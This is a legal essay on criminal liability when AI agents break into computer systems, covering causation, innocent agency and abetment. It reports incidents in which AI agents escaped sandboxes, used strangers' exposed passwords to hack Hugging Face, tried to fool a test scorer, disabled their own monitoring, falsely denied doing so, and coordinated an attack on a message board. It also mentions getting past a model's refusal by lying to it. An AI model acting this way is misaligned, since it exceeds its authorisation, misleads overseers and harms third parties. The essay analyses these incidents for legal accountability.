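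By 16 October OpenAI had published 19 cases, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (October 2026). Four days later it described two recent cases in which agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, as ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (October 2026). These disclosures cannot show how often such incidents happen, because they depend on which records a company searches and what it chooses to publish. Hugging Face detected its intrusion itself, but Services Australia and the two organisations that Anthropic reached learned of theirs from the developer.

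### The evidence an investigator needs

An investigation starts with the exact text of the task, the standing instructions and everything else the agent read. A summary such as "research medical spending" can sound harmless and still omit details that matter. It is unclear from the public record whether the full instruction told the agent to stay within public data, or rewarded it for finding figures that others lacked. In the Hugging Face case, other agents' messages also matter. One agent hesitated over an attack because it was unauthorised, then went ahead after another agent posted "GO" on the message board. OpenAI's original instructions alone would not explain that change.

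Next, the investigator needs to know who issued each password or access key, for what purpose, and how the agent obtained it. OpenAI had given its agents a shared login to the package service, and they used it to build their first message board without breaking into anything. The Hugging Face users' passwords belonged to strangers who had left them exposed online. Leaving a password exposed does not give others permission to use it. The company's role in what followed also differs greatly depending on whether the agent found the password exposed or the company deliberately shared it.

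Someone also decided which safeguards to leave out, and a prosecutor considering charges against individuals would need that person's name. OpenAI lists the missing safeguards but attributes the decisions to the company as a whole. The investigator should ask what that person believed about the remaining protection, the sandbox. Running a hacking test without filters looks reasonable if they had good grounds to think the sandbox would hold, but much less so if they knew that agents had already escaped it.

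That makes the earlier warnings especially important. OpenAI calls the incident the result of "a rare and unexpected confluence of events". Yet by the time the tests resumed on 7 July, agents had already reached the internet against the rules and taken over the package service. In May, one had used a stranger's exposed Hugging Face key to look for a missing file, much as the agent in the price-collection case used a stranger's password. In OpenAI's favour, it had closed the known route before restarting, and the agents escaped through a flaw nobody had known about. Different people had also seen different warnings. One team saw the message board in May, and different staff dealt with the alerts in June and July. An investigator would have to find out who received each warning, what was in it and whether that person could have stopped the tests. It would matter a good deal whether the staff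 on call on 27 June knew what the other team had seen in May.

Action logs should show what the agents did, but an investigator cannot assume they are complete. METR had about 1,300 transcripts and estimated that they covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board. Most transcripts were missing something, the times of individual actions had to be estimated, and about 7% contained false entries that agents had made, apparently as small tests. There was so much material that METR relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of it, although that model had taken part in the attack, and METR acknowledges that it could not rule out misleading analysis. The commercial models that Hugging Face first tried refused to process the attack logs because their safety filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so Hugging Face used a model it could run on its own computers.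 A court would want people to check the crucial entries, preferably against the victim's logs, which the agents had less reason to alter.

The hardest part is establishing who knew what, and when. Companies' public accounts help but change over time. In its first statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) called its findings preliminary and did not mention the episodes of May, June and early July, which bear most directly on fault. METR's independent report does not fill that gap. OpenAI set the dates that METR could examine, and the agreed scope excluded the safeguards and the company's response. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report. METR says that concern about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators affected some of its drafting decisions, though it stands by its conclusions. The report is therefore good evidence of what the agents did but weak evidence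 about the people in charge of them.

To identify those people, an investigator would turn to the alerts, staff messages, and the records of the decisions to continue on 27 June and restart on 7 July. Some material may be unavailable because OpenAI's outside lawyers took part in the response, assisted by the security company CrowdStrike, and many legal systems protect confidential communications with lawyers. Anthropic's account follows the engineering practice of reviewing failures without blaming individuals, which encourages staff to be frank but leaves out the names a prosecutor would need.

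### A model's own explanation

Many AI agents write out their reasoning as they work, and in these cases the text can read like a confession. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) quotes one agent: "external infrastructure exploit is outside intended scope. However task impossible, peers doing it." Such text matters because it shows that the information needed to recognise the problem was present, and because it can help people catch misconduct early. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face.

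The text is much weaker evidence of why an agent acted. The model produces its reasoning and its actions by the same trained process, and training that scores only results does nothing to make the reasoning accurate. A stated reason may have led to the action, or it may just be plausible text that the model wrote before an action it would have taken anyway.

In all four runs of Claude Opus 4.7, the model wrote that the company it was attacking was real, and continued. It added in only two of them that the company must be part of the exercise, so this apparently honest mistake may have made no difference. Anthropic concludes that the model continued because it assumed that real systems were part of the challenge, a stronger claim than its own description of the runs supports. Claude Mythos 5 wrote that publishing its package on the real internet would be "NOT okay", then decided that it was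 in a simulation, partly because the computers' calendars showed 2026, which was the actual year.

The agents that attacked Hugging Face gave several reasons for the attack. OpenAI first reported that the agents were trying to get the answers to the test. METR found that the most common reason was to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it, while other agents were looking for passwords or solutions to particular tasks. Many already had a way to produce the secret codes they were supposed to retrieve, but expected the scorer to check how they had got them as well. OpenAI's version of the test did not check this, so the attack could not have improved the agents' scores.

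Explanations given afterwards deserve even less weight. In one of the two monitoring cases from October, the agent falsely denied what it had done. OpenAI said the behaviour might be "benign" over-persistence, but that it had no satisfying explanation.

A better way to find a cause is to repeat the task with one thing changed, as with the unblocked site in the price-collection case. OpenAI did something similar after the incident by giving models the standing instructions and surrounding software of its public products. In some comparisons, their tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym fell by a factor of more than 100. This is better evidence of the effect of the missing safeguards than quotations from the agents. METR could not run such experiments on the research model behind most of the attack, because OpenAI had closed off access to it. This was a sensible safety measure,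 but a criminal investigation would need the company to preserve the exact model and allow controlled access to it.

Even a perfectly accurate explanation would describe only the software. It becomes evidence against someone at the company only if that person read it, or received a warning based on it, in time to act.

### Rogue AI or human carelessness

News reports quickly adopted the first description; *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026) is typical. Some facts support this description. Nobody told the agents to attack Hugging Face, many recognised that they were acting outside their task, and Axios reports that none alerted OpenAI. Of the agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% soon joined in, although this figure excludes those that had read the board, objected and left. One of the independent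 investigators, writing in a personal capacity in Planned Obsolescence, calls the incident "a major warning shot".

*The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* is more sceptical. Under the heading "17,600 actions do not make a rogue AI", it separates what the models did from what the surrounding system permitted, and this puts more weight on people's decisions. OpenAI gave extremely persistent agents a test of 898 tasks, 198 of which no model had ever solved, left the monitors off, and restarted after a serious warning. Its training had also rewarded some of the same behaviour. For example, an agent broke into part of its test environment, copied the reference answer and received a high score. Anthropic likewise calls its own incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure" than a failure of the model's training. Anthropic has a commercial interest in that description because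 it sells the model, but the false statement about internet access and the open connection support it.

The two readings are compatible, and a prosecutor needs both. The agents' conduct establishes what happened to the victim, and the staff's decisions determine whether there is anyone to charge. The readings can conflict on foreseeability, because the more novel the agents' behaviour, the easier it is for staff to say that nobody could have expected it. In the Hugging Face case, the record from May to 5 July considerably weakens that claim, although it does not establish that any one person knew all the facts. Anthropic's case depends on a simpler question, whether someone should have checked a connection. The Medicare case is the least settled, since the public record does not show who ran the agent without its usual safeguards or why the company took nearly two months to document the breach.

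## Whose act it was: causation, tools and innocent agents

A prosecutor who knows who switched off a safeguard must still connect something that person did to the break-in the software later carried out. Usually this means proving that the person caused the break-in. For some offences, the prosecutor can also argue that the software's conduct counts as the person's own, carried out with a tool or through a blameless helper.

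### Causes in fact and in law

An act is a factual cause of harm if the harm would not have happened without it. In the price-collection case, the agent logged in only because the firm instructed it, the developer released the model, and someone carelessly left the password in a public file. Each of these acts is a factual cause, and one could find many others.

Courts shorten the list by applying the test of legal causation: the accused must have contributed significantly to the result, and no later event must have replaced that contribution as the legal cause. The contribution need not be the main one. In an English case decided in 1991, a man had shot another, who died about two months later because doctors mishandled a complication of his treatment. The Court of Appeal held that the jury did not have to weigh the doctors' mistake against the shooting if the shooting had contributed significantly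 to the death.

If another person freely decides to act, however, the act is theirs. In *R v Kennedy (No 2)*, Kennedy prepared a syringe of heroin for Marco Bosque, who wanted something to make him sleep. Bosque injected himself and died. A jury convicted Kennedy of manslaughter, but the House of Lords quashed the conviction in 2007 because Bosque knew what he was doing and the injection was therefore his own act. WLR Daily's *R v Kennedy (No 2)* (2007) reports that a supplier is "never" guilty of manslaughter for supplying a drug that a fully informed and responsible adult freely takes.

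*Causing trouble* (2007), a commentary on the judgment, reproduces the authorities behind it. H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré wrote in *Causation in the Law* that a second person's "free, deliberate, and informed" intervention normally relieves the first actor of responsibility, if the second person means to exploit the situation and is not acting in concert with the first. The academic lawyer Glanville Williams wrote that urging a friend to do something may make it much more likely, but does not cause it in the way that a stove causes water to boil. This is why the law needs a separate category for accessories.

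The rule can leave nobody guilty of a death. Injecting heroin was not itself an offence in England, so Bosque committed no crime that Kennedy could have assisted. *Causing trouble* points out that the outcome could differ in countries where using the drug is a crime.

### Whether an AI system can break the chain

In ordinary language, an AI agent that finds a stranger's password and uses it has chosen its own means. If that choice breaks the chain of causation, as Bosque's did, neither the firm nor the developer caused the break-in.

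The argument for this view is that the people who built and deployed the agent gave up control over its individual steps, and none of them picked the harmful one. Jurors might well find this persuasive. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) asked 50 people in Britain and the United States about an AI system that hacks into bank accounts after a user tells it to make money. Participants rated the system's causal role at 80 out of 100 on average and the user's at 42. In a second experiment, participants who read that the user had also told the system to hack the accounts rated the user at 82 and the system at 62. Adding the developer to the story lowered the ratings for the user but not for the system.

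No judge directed these participants on the law, and a rating of 42 is compatible with a significant contribution. They also did not apply anything like the but-for test, since they put the chance that the accounts would have been hacked without the user at 38 out of 100, although the user's request set the system going. The experiments are a useful warning to prosecutors about what a jury may find natural, but they do not settle the law.

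I think the legal argument against a break in the chain is stronger.

The rule in *Kennedy* concerns the acts of a second person, and the Lords based it on the assumption that informed adults have free will. They recognised exceptions for the young and for people acting under deception or duress. It would be odd to hold that a computer program can break the chain of causation when a seven-year-old cannot.

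It would also let criminals escape liability by delegating. Suppose a thief tells an AI agent to empty a stranger's bank account and lets it choose the method. If that choice broke the chain of causation, the thief would not be a principal. The thief could not be an accessory either, because the software cannot commit an offence.

Courts would also have to examine the software's state of mind. The instructions in Anthropic's misconfigured tests wrongly stated that the models had no internet access, and a person misled in that way would not break the chain of causation. Some of the agents that attacked Hugging Face wrote that the attack was outside their task. A person who knew that probably would break the chain. Whether a company had caused a break-in would then depend on what a model wrote, which is poor evidence of why it acted.

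People do not cause everything their software does, however. An event that is nobody's free decision can still break the chain of causation if it is extraordinary enough, as when lightning kills a wounded man on his way to hospital. The House of Lords drew a similar line in the *Empress Car* case of 1998. A stranger had opened the unlocked tap on a company's diesel tank, and the diesel ran into a river. The Lords held that the company had caused the pollution because vandalism is ordinary, whereas a terrorist attack would have been extraordinary. It did not matter whether the company could have foreseen that vandals would strike its own tank.

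In *Kennedy* the Lords confined that reasoning to its statutory setting, so a court could not simply apply it to hacking. The reasoning is still a sensible model for software. If an agent takes a forbidden shortcut in 3 of every 100 blocked tasks, the shortcut is not extraordinary, and the developer's own test results would prove it. On this approach both the firm and the developer could have caused the break-in, and their guilt would depend on fault.

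### Amazon v. Perplexity

Many hacking offences are defined without reference to causation. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking, punishes whoever "intentionally accesses" a computer without authorisation and thereby obtains information. If software logs in, a court has to decide who accessed the computer.

The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, addressed this in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI* on 4 August 2026, in an opinion by Judge Milan Smith (2026). Perplexity makes a web browser called Comet with an optional AI agent, the Assistant, which can shop on Amazon for its user. The Assistant takes screenshots of the user's browser, sends them to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions on how to navigate the site. Amazon had told Perplexity both before and after Comet's release that Perplexity's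 AI products were not allowed in the shop. Perplexity chose not to have the Assistant identify itself to websites as an AI agent. If the Assistant had identified itself, Amazon could have blocked it.

Amazon sued in November 2025 under the CFAA and a similar California statute. In March 2026 a district judge, who had indicated that it was a close call, granted a preliminary injunction, an order to stop while the case continued. The appeal was about that order, so the judges asked only whether Amazon was likely to win, and there has been no trial of the facts. The case is civil, but the CFAA is primarily a criminal statute, and its terms mean the same in both kinds of case.

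Amazon argued that the Assistant acts autonomously and that its actions belong to the company whose servers direct it. Perplexity compared the Assistant to Apple's Safari browser filling in a customer's address at the checkout, and said that any intent behind its actions was the user's. The court held that the Assistant itself could not be the one accessing Amazon's computers, because the statute's "whoever" means a person and the Assistant is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". On the facts before it, the court concluded that the user had accessed the computers with the Assistant's help, and that Perplexity had not used the tool to access them. Perplexity's servers never communicated directly with Amazon's, and receiving screenshots and sending instructions did not by themselves amount to access.

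The court also relied on the rule of lenity, under which judges resolve a real ambiguity in a criminal statute against liability. It worried that if Perplexity were breaking into Amazon's computers, Perplexity's customers might be guilty of conspiracy or of aiding and abetting. It reached the same result under the California statute, even though that statute also covers a person who causes a computer to be accessed.

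In the opinion, Smith expressly leaves open whether Perplexity might, on a different record, control the Assistant in a way that means Perplexity itself enters Amazon's servers. He also does not decide whether the access was unauthorised or whether Perplexity could be liable in tort (the law of civil wrongs), and he disclaims any attempt to create a general regime for AI agents. Mealey's *Amazon Asks Ninth Circuit For En Banc Review Of Agentic AI Injunction* (2026) reports that Amazon asked a larger panel to rehear the case. A software industry association supported the request, complaining of "profound uncertainty" about when an operator answers for what its agent does, according to MLex's *Software group backs rehearing in Amazon case against Perplexity AI* (2026). MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court turned Amazon down on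 10 September. The district judge had already set the trial for 27 September 2027, as Miller's *Amazon-Perplexity AI dispute over AI shopping agents gets trial date* (2026) reports.

The opinion's main limitation for unintended acts is that the Assistant was doing what its users had asked. In the price-collection case, a prosecutor would read the opinion broadly to mean that a user accesses whatever the user's tool gets into. The firm would answer that a user accesses only what they sent the tool to visit. The court referred to help with "specific acts" and stressed that the facts were narrow, which supports the firm somewhat but doesn't settle the point. Even on the broad reading, the prosecutor would have to prove that the access was intentional.

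In *AI Agents and the CFAA*, Kerr (2026) proposes a test for authorisation, which the court did not address. Someone who borrows a password shares the account holder's authorisation only while acting as the holder's agent. That might protect an AI shopping assistant that does only what the account holder asked. It would not help the firm in the price-collection case, because nobody had lent the firm the password.

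Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026) connects the ruling with the intrusions at Hugging Face and elsewhere, and observes that a person does the accessing but it is hard to work out which one. In those intrusions, there is no need to choose between developer and user, because each company was both. OpenAI also ran the agents on its own systems, with no customer's browser in between, so the facts that helped Perplexity would not help OpenAI. English law largely avoids the problem of identifying who did the accessing. The test under the Computer Misuse Act 1990 is whether a person caused a computer to perform any function with intent to secure access that they knew was unauthorised. Typing an instruction to an AI agent easily satisfies the first part, so the case would depend on intent and knowledge.

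### The innocent agent rule

Long before computers, courts dealt with people who got others to carry out their crimes unknowingly. The Attorney-General's Department's *11.3 Innocent agency* describes the English case of *R v Michael* (1840). A mother who wanted her baby dead gave the baby's nurse a vial of poison, said it was medicine and asked her to administer it. The nurse did not, but her five-year-old son found the vial and gave the baby a fatal dose. The law treated the boy's act as the mother's, and she was guilty of murder even though the death she intended came about in a way she had not planned.

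The rule is consistent with *Kennedy*. A small child or a deceived adult does not make the kind of free and informed decision that breaks the chain of causation, so the law can attribute the act to the person who induced them to act. Modern codes word the rule in different ways, and some wordings fit software better than others.

| Law | What the accused must do | Does the text require a person in between? |
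|---|---|---|
| US federal law, 18 U.S.C. 2(b) | Wilfully cause an act that would be an offence if the accused or another did it | No |
| *Model Penal Code*, section 2.06(2)(a) | Cause the conduct, with the fault that the offence requires | Yes, "an innocent or irresponsible person" |
| Australian *Criminal Code*, section 11.3 | Procure the conduct, with the required fault for every physical element | Yes, "another person" |
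| German Criminal Code, section 25(1) | Commit the offence "through another" | Yes, on the usual reading |
| Statute of the International Criminal Court, article 25(3)(a) | Commit the crime through another person, whether or not that person is responsible | Yes |

The American provision is the easiest to apply to software. According to the official notes in the United States Code's *Principals* (2011), it covers someone who causes an indispensable element of an offence through "an innocent agent or instrumentality". Congress added the word "willfully" in 1951, and the word also appears in the Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction, *4.2 Aiding and Abetting (18 U.S.C. § 2(b))*.

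The best-known application of the rule to AI is criminal law professor Gabriel Hallevy's *The Criminal Liability of Artificial Intelligence Entities* (2010), which proposes three models of liability. The first, perpetration via another, attributes no human qualities to the AI system and treats it as an innocent agent (Bar News, *Machina Sapiens Criminalis*). The perpetrator is either a developer who builds the system to commit a crime or a user who orders it to commit one, according to Damani's *Criminal Liability of Artificial Intelligence (Part I)* (2020). The second model covers foreseeable crimes that nobody ordered, and the third covers the liability of the AI system itself.

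### Innocent agent or tool

Coco (2026), in *Modes of Liability for AI-Enabled Crimes in International Criminal Law*, objects that an AI system is not a person, so nobody can commit a crime through it as "another person". In his view the system is literally an instrument, so he would treat a specialist who corrupts the data of an enemy's targeting system, causing it to strike civilians, as a direct perpetrator, much like someone pulling a trigger. Several other scholars prefer the innocent agent rule for such cases. Hallevy has used both ideas, and in *I, Robot- I, Criminal* he compares robots used as mere tools with screwdrivers, cars and telephones.

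Coco's description is more accurate, but as he says, the choice does not matter much, because the human is a perpetrator either way. A person who deliberately uses an AI agent to steal is guilty of theft under both descriptions. In Australia, where the innocent agent provision requires another person, a prosecutor would charge the user as the one who committed the offence.

Whether software is called a tool or an innocent agent could matter for offences that only certain people can commit. In the Second Circuit's *United States of America v. William Ruffin* (1979), the statute punished people connected with a federally funded agency who stole or misapplied its money. The court held that a defendant without that connection could be guilty through an innocent agent who had it. If an outsider tricked such an agency's payment software, the defence could argue that no connected person had acted.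 The prosecutor could answer that section 2(b) requires only that the act would be an offence if "another" did it, and that a connected employee would be such a person. Nobody seems to have tested this argument on software, and a fraud charge would usually make it unnecessary. Under Australian law, the outsider would not be guilty of an offence restricted to officials even if the agent were human.

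The labels can also mislead. Calling an AI an "innocent agent" implies that it has a will of its own, so the defence may argue that the AI's choice broke the chain of causation. If it is called a "tool", the implication is that whatever the software does is the user's act. Under either label, the prosecutor must prove the fault that the offence requires.

### When the agent exceeds its task

The Australian guide gives the example of someone who induces an unwitting helper to take another person's goods from a storeroom. The helper's act counts as the instigator's, so the instigator is guilty of theft. But if a shopkeeper sends a helper to collect the shop's own goods and the helper also takes the neighbour's, the shopkeeper has not stolen anything, because the shopkeeper did not intend the theft.

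The firm in the price-collection case is in the shopkeeper's position, because its owner asked only for prices. In Australia, procuring conduct means causing it intentionally, and the owner did not intend the login. American federal law requires the owner to have caused the act wilfully. The *Model Penal Code* is slightly wider because it requires only the fault specified for the offence, so recklessness could be enough if the offence requires no more than that. But an owner who had no idea that the agent might break in was not reckless either.

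For the same reason, the innocent agent rule does not cover the developer. The developer had a figure for how often its model misbehaved and released the model anyway, but it did so to sell software, not to get into the competitor's computer. Its rules also forbade what the agent did. If the developer is guilty of anything, it will be because of what it knew about the risk, and a prosecutor will need an offence for which that knowledge is enough.

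Suppose instead that the owner wants the customer list, knows that the competitor keeps it private, and tells the agent, "Get me their customer list, I don't care how." The agent finds the same password and logs in. The owner never saw the password and did not choose the method, but the mother in *Michael* did not choose the boy either. The owner wanted an unauthorised copy of the list, so a court can treat the agent's login as the owner's act, whether it calls the software a tool or an innocent agent.

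Wanting the list is not enough by itself. An owner who thought that the competitor had published it, or that the agent would buy it from a data broker, did not intend a break-in. Careful wording does not protect an owner who writes "research their customers" while expecting the agent to break in, although the case is harder to prove. An owner who asked only for prices and was delighted to receive the list is not guilty of the earlier login, because in criminal law the fault must exist at the time of the conduct. In agency law, by contrast, a principal can approve a deal afterwards and be bound by it. Using the list, or sending the agent back for more, would be new conduct with a different state of mind.

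The developer's position also changes when the owner deliberately uses the agent to steal the list. The owner's free and informed decision then comes between the developer and the break-in, and under *Kennedy* that normally prevents the developer from being a principal. There was no such decision in the original case, so the developer has a better causal argument when its customer is a thief than when nobody wanted the break-in.

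## When a person instigates an AI: abetment

A user who intentionally gets an AI agent to commit a crime is guilty even without the law of abetment, because a court can treat the agent's act as the user's own. Abetment matters when the agent doesn't do what the user asked. The agent may refuse, which leaves no act to attribute to anyone, or it may commit a different crime. Long-standing rules cover both situations when the go-between is human, but whether they extend to software depends mostly on the wording of each country's statute.

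### Why abetment assumes two people

Under the rule in *Kennedy*, a man who talks a friend into a burglary does not commit it himself, but he is still guilty of burglary under English law. In *R v Jogee*, the UK Supreme Court's leading judgment on accessories, Hughes and Toulson (2016) explain that he shares in the physical act and the blame for it because he encouraged or assisted the burglar.

On this account, the second person receives the encouragement, does the act and commits the offence. An AI agent can do the act, and it can receive an instruction in the sense that the text changes what it does next, although typing a command into software is more like starting a machine than persuading a friend. But it cannot commit an offence. A statute that requires someone else to commit an offence will therefore not cover a user who instructed only software, while one that requires only an act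 might.

### The wording of India's code

India's penal code goes further than most in separating the act from the guilt of whoever does it. *The Bharatiya Nyaya Sanhita, 2023* (BNS) replaced the Indian Penal Code of 1860 on 1 July 2024. According to PRS Legislative Research, the new code largely retains the old provisions. *BNS Section 46*, a page on the legal reference site devgan.in, matches that section with section 108 of the 1860 code, so older arguments about abetment still apply.

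Section 45 lists three ways to abet "the doing of a thing". Under clause (a), the abettor instigates "any person" to do it. Under clause (b), the abettor conspires with "one or more other person or persons", and an act or illegal omission follows. Under clause (c), the abettor intentionally aids "the doing of that thing", and the clause does not mention a second person.

Clauses (a) and (b) therefore depend on the word "person", which the code defines as including "any company or association or body of persons, whether incorporated or not". Prakruti N (2023), in *Criminal Liability of Artificial Intelligence*, argues from the same definition in the old code that "includes" leaves the list open, and that an AI able to make independent decisions could qualify. As support, the article mentions that Saudi Arabia gave a robot citizenship. Chawla (2015), in *The Equations of Bots and the Law, Part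 I*, reads the definition as covering human beings and, as an exception, companies and other groups, so bots remain outside the code until the legislature makes a further exception for them. Chawla was writing about a shopping bot that had bought ecstasy pills and a counterfeit passport for a Swiss art exhibition.

Chawla's reading is the better one. The definition is open-ended, but it adds only groups of human beings to individual ones, and Saudi citizenship does not alter an Indian statute. A stronger reason is that, under section 3(2) of the code, an expression explained in one part has the same meaning in every other part. Section 1(3) makes "every person" liable to punishment, so if an AI agent were a person whom someone could instigate, a court could also fine or imprison it. Section 2 would let a judge avoid this by finding that the context required two meanings, but the judge would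 then be giving "person" an unusual meaning only where it helped the prosecution.

A prosecutor could make a stronger argument from the first explanation attached to section 45. It treats anyone who causes "a thing to be done" by wilful misrepresentation as having instigated it, without specifying who does the thing. Read literally, this covers a user who gets past a model's refusal by lying to it, for example by claiming that a break-in is an authorised security test. The defence would answer that an explanation clarifies clause (a) and cannot delete "any person" from it. It could also argue that nobody can deceive software. England had the same difficulty with fraud until 2006, when Parliament provided that a person could make a false representation to a machine, but section 45 has no such provision.

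Clause (b) does not cover a lone user, because conspiracy requires an agreement between people. Two employees who agree to have an agent break into a computer conspire with each other, regardless of the agent's legal status.

Clause (c) is the most promising. A second explanation provides that a person aids an act by doing anything "in order to facilitate the commission of that act", provided that it does so. Giving an AI agent a stolen password for a break-in fits those words. The objection is that aid ordinarily implies somebody to help. Loading one's own gun is not aiding the gun, and if an AI agent is likewise a tool, its user is carrying out the break-in rather than assisting with it.

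Section 46 removes the need for a guilty principal. A person abets an offence by abetting an act that "would be an offence, if committed by a person capable by law" of committing one and having the abettor's intention or knowledge. A court applying this test disregards the mind of whoever did the act and asks whether a legally capable adult with the abettor's mind would be guilty of doing the same thing. The section's illustrations include a child under seven who causes a death, a man of unsound mind who burns down a house, and someone who takes another's property honestly believing that it belongs to the instigator. None of them commits an offence, but the instigator is guilty each time. Much of what other countries handle through the innocent agent rule is therefore abetment in India.

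Suppose a user gives an agent a stranger's password and tells it to copy the stranger's files. If a capable adult with the user's knowledge copied the files instead, the act would be hacking. India punishes hacking under a separate statute, the Information Technology Act, 2000, but section 49 of the BNS, which sets the punishment for successful abetment, also covers offences under such special laws.

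The defence can reasonably reply that section 46 relaxes the requirements for the person abetted but still requires there to be one. Its third explanation refers to "the person abetted", and every illustration involves a human being. The prosecution can answer that illustrations are only examples, and that the main text refers to "the commission of an act". No Indian court appears to have decided the point. Where a penal provision has two reasonable readings, Indian judges normally prefer the one that favours the accused, so a prosecutor would be unwise to rely on abetment if any other charge were available.

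### When the agent refuses

Under the BNS, instigation is an offence even if it fails. If A urges B to murder C and B refuses, A has still abetted murder. For most offences punishable with imprisonment, section 56 sets the maximum prison term for a failed abetment at a quarter of the longest term for the offence itself. Hacking carries up to three years, so someone who urges another person to hack and is refused could get up to nine months.

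The meaning of "any person" therefore matters in practice. If the phrase covered AI systems, anyone in India who seriously asked a chatbot to break into a neighbour's email would commit an offence on sending the message, even if the chatbot refused at once. Section 48 would extend the offence to people abroad who asked for an act in India. The aiding limb would not cover a refused request, because the aid must actually facilitate the act. Some people will think it right to hold the user liable, since a refusal does not make the user less dangerous. But this reading of "any person" would also turn a great many chat records into evidence of completed crimes, and a judge might well want Parliament to decide that. If abetment did not apply, the prosecutor would have to prove an attempt, which requires more than preparation.

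English law probably covers the refused request already. Sections 44 to 46 of the Serious Crime Act 2007 make it an offence to encourage or assist crime, even if nobody goes on to commit it. Section 44 applies to a person who intends to encourage or assist an offence, and section 45 to one who believes that the offence will happen and that their act will encourage or assist it. Section 46 covers someone who believes that one or more of several offences will happen, without knowing which. None of these sections expressly requires the encouragement to reach another person.

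The prosecution must prove that the act, if done, would amount to an offence. Section 47 lets it prove the fault element from the defendant's own state of mind, as though the defendant were doing the act. This is close to the Indian test, but without the words "any person", which are an obstacle to prosecution in India. A user who seriously told an agent to empty someone's bank account, and was refused, would therefore have a weaker defence in England than in India. A court would still have to accept that an instruction to software can "encourage or assist" an offence, and an attempt charge may be simpler.

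American federal law is narrower. The general solicitation statute covers only violent felonies and requires the instigator to intend that "another person" commit one. If an AI refused a person's request to hack, a prosecutor would have to charge that person with attempt.

### No offence to be an accessory to

When the act does happen, English and American law still require somebody to have committed the offence, a requirement that section 46 removes in India. The English Accessories and Abettors Act 1861 applies to those who help or encourage "the commission of any indictable offence". Section 2(a) of title 18 of the United States Code treats anyone who aids or induces an offence against the United States as a principal.

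English judges have applied this strictly. In *Thornton v Mitchell*, decided in 1940, a bus driver reversed on his conductor's signals and hit pedestrians. The driver had not been careless, so there was no offence of careless driving for the conductor to abet, and neither man was guilty. The Court of Appeal was more flexible in *R v Millward* in the 1990s. An employer had sent a worker onto the road with a badly maintained trailer, which came loose and killed someone. The worker did not know about the defect and was not guilty, but had still carried out the conduct element of the offence by driving the dangerous vehicle, which was enough to convict the employer of procuring the offence.

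*Millward* shows that an accessory can sometimes be convicted without a guilty principal, but a human was driving in that case. The English hacking offence requires "a person" who causes a computer to perform a function. When an agent logs in, the only person who might fit those words is someone behind it, such as the user. Either that person committed the offence directly or there was no offence, and either way there was nothing for an accessory to help with. The Ninth Circuit's reading of "whoever" in the Amazon case leads to the same result under American law.

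Coco reaches this conclusion for international crimes too. Instigation is punishable only if it leads to a crime or an attempted one, and aid must contribute to a crime, so a person cannot be an accessory to conduct carried out entirely by an autonomous system. In his contrasting example, an intelligence officer helps develop a biased profiling system, which a government then uses to round up members of an ethnic or religious group. The officer can be an accessory because human officials commit those crimes.

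The obstacle therefore disappears when a human in the chain is guilty. If the firm's owner deliberately uses an agent to steal a customer list, the owner has committed an offence, and the developer could in principle be an accessory to it. Hughes and Toulson observe that an arms supplier may intentionally help a buyer to commit a crime without wanting it to happen. But the supplier must still intend to assist and know the essential facts. A company that sells general-purpose software to thousands of strangers usually falls well short of these requirements.

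Another way around the obstacle would be to attribute intention to the software. Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, argue that the law can treat AI conduct as intentional for particular doctrines without making AI systems persons. They apply the idea to litigation that includes wrongful death claims against a chatbot provider. In the law of accessories, it would supply the guilty mind that the agent lacks, but most offences also require a person, and the agent would still not be one. A civil court can adopt a legal fiction to decide who pays compensation, but a criminal court ought to wait for a legislature to authorise it, because the court would be using the fiction to convict a human being.

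### Liability for a different crime

Instigators often get something other than what they asked for. In a treatise first published in 1762, which Hughes and Toulson quote, the English judge Michael Foster wrote that instigators were responsible for any crime that was a "probable consequence" of their advice. If A advises B to rob C, and B kills C during the robbery, A is an accessory to murder, even if A did not want C killed.

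English courts abandoned this rule in the nineteenth century. In *R v Collison* (1831), two men went out at night to steal apples, and one attacked a watchman with a bludgeon. The judge told the jury that the other man was guilty of the attack only if the two had also shared a purpose of violently resisting arrest. In 1984 the Privy Council, a London court that hears appeals from some Commonwealth countries, made the law harsher again by holding that a person who joined in one crime was guilty of another if he had foreseen that his companion might commit it and had carried on.

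*Jogee* ended that rule in February 2016. Ameen Jogee had encouraged a friend, who then stabbed a man to death. According to Guildhall Chambers' *Ruling on Joint Enterprise* (2016), the court held that earlier judges had wrongly equated foresight with an intention to assist, when foresight is only evidence of that intention. The Human Rights Law Centre notes that the ruling did not automatically invalidate earlier convictions. Australia's High Court declined to follow *Jogee* later that year. Under the Australian federal code, a person who intends to aid one offence can be guilty of another they were reckless about, but only if "the other person" committed it.

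Under English law, an accessory does not have to know every detail of the crime. In *Maxwell*, a member of a Northern Irish paramilitary group guided a car to an inn, knowing that the men in it planned a violent attack but not whether they would shoot or bomb. He was guilty of assisting the bombing because it was one of the crimes he intended to help with. Similarly, a user who tells an agent to do "whatever damage you can" could not use the agent's choice of method as a defence, although the user would be charged with causing the damage through the agent rather than with assisting it.

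India kept a rule very like Foster's. Under section 51, when someone abets one act and "a different act is done", the abettor is liable for the different act if it was a probable result of the abetting, and if the instigation influenced whoever did it or the abettor's help was used for it. A man who arms two others for a midnight robbery can be guilty of murder if they kill a householder who resists. But a man who instigates the burning of a house is not guilty of theft if the arsonist also steals from it, because the theft is a distinct act and not a probable consequence of the fire.

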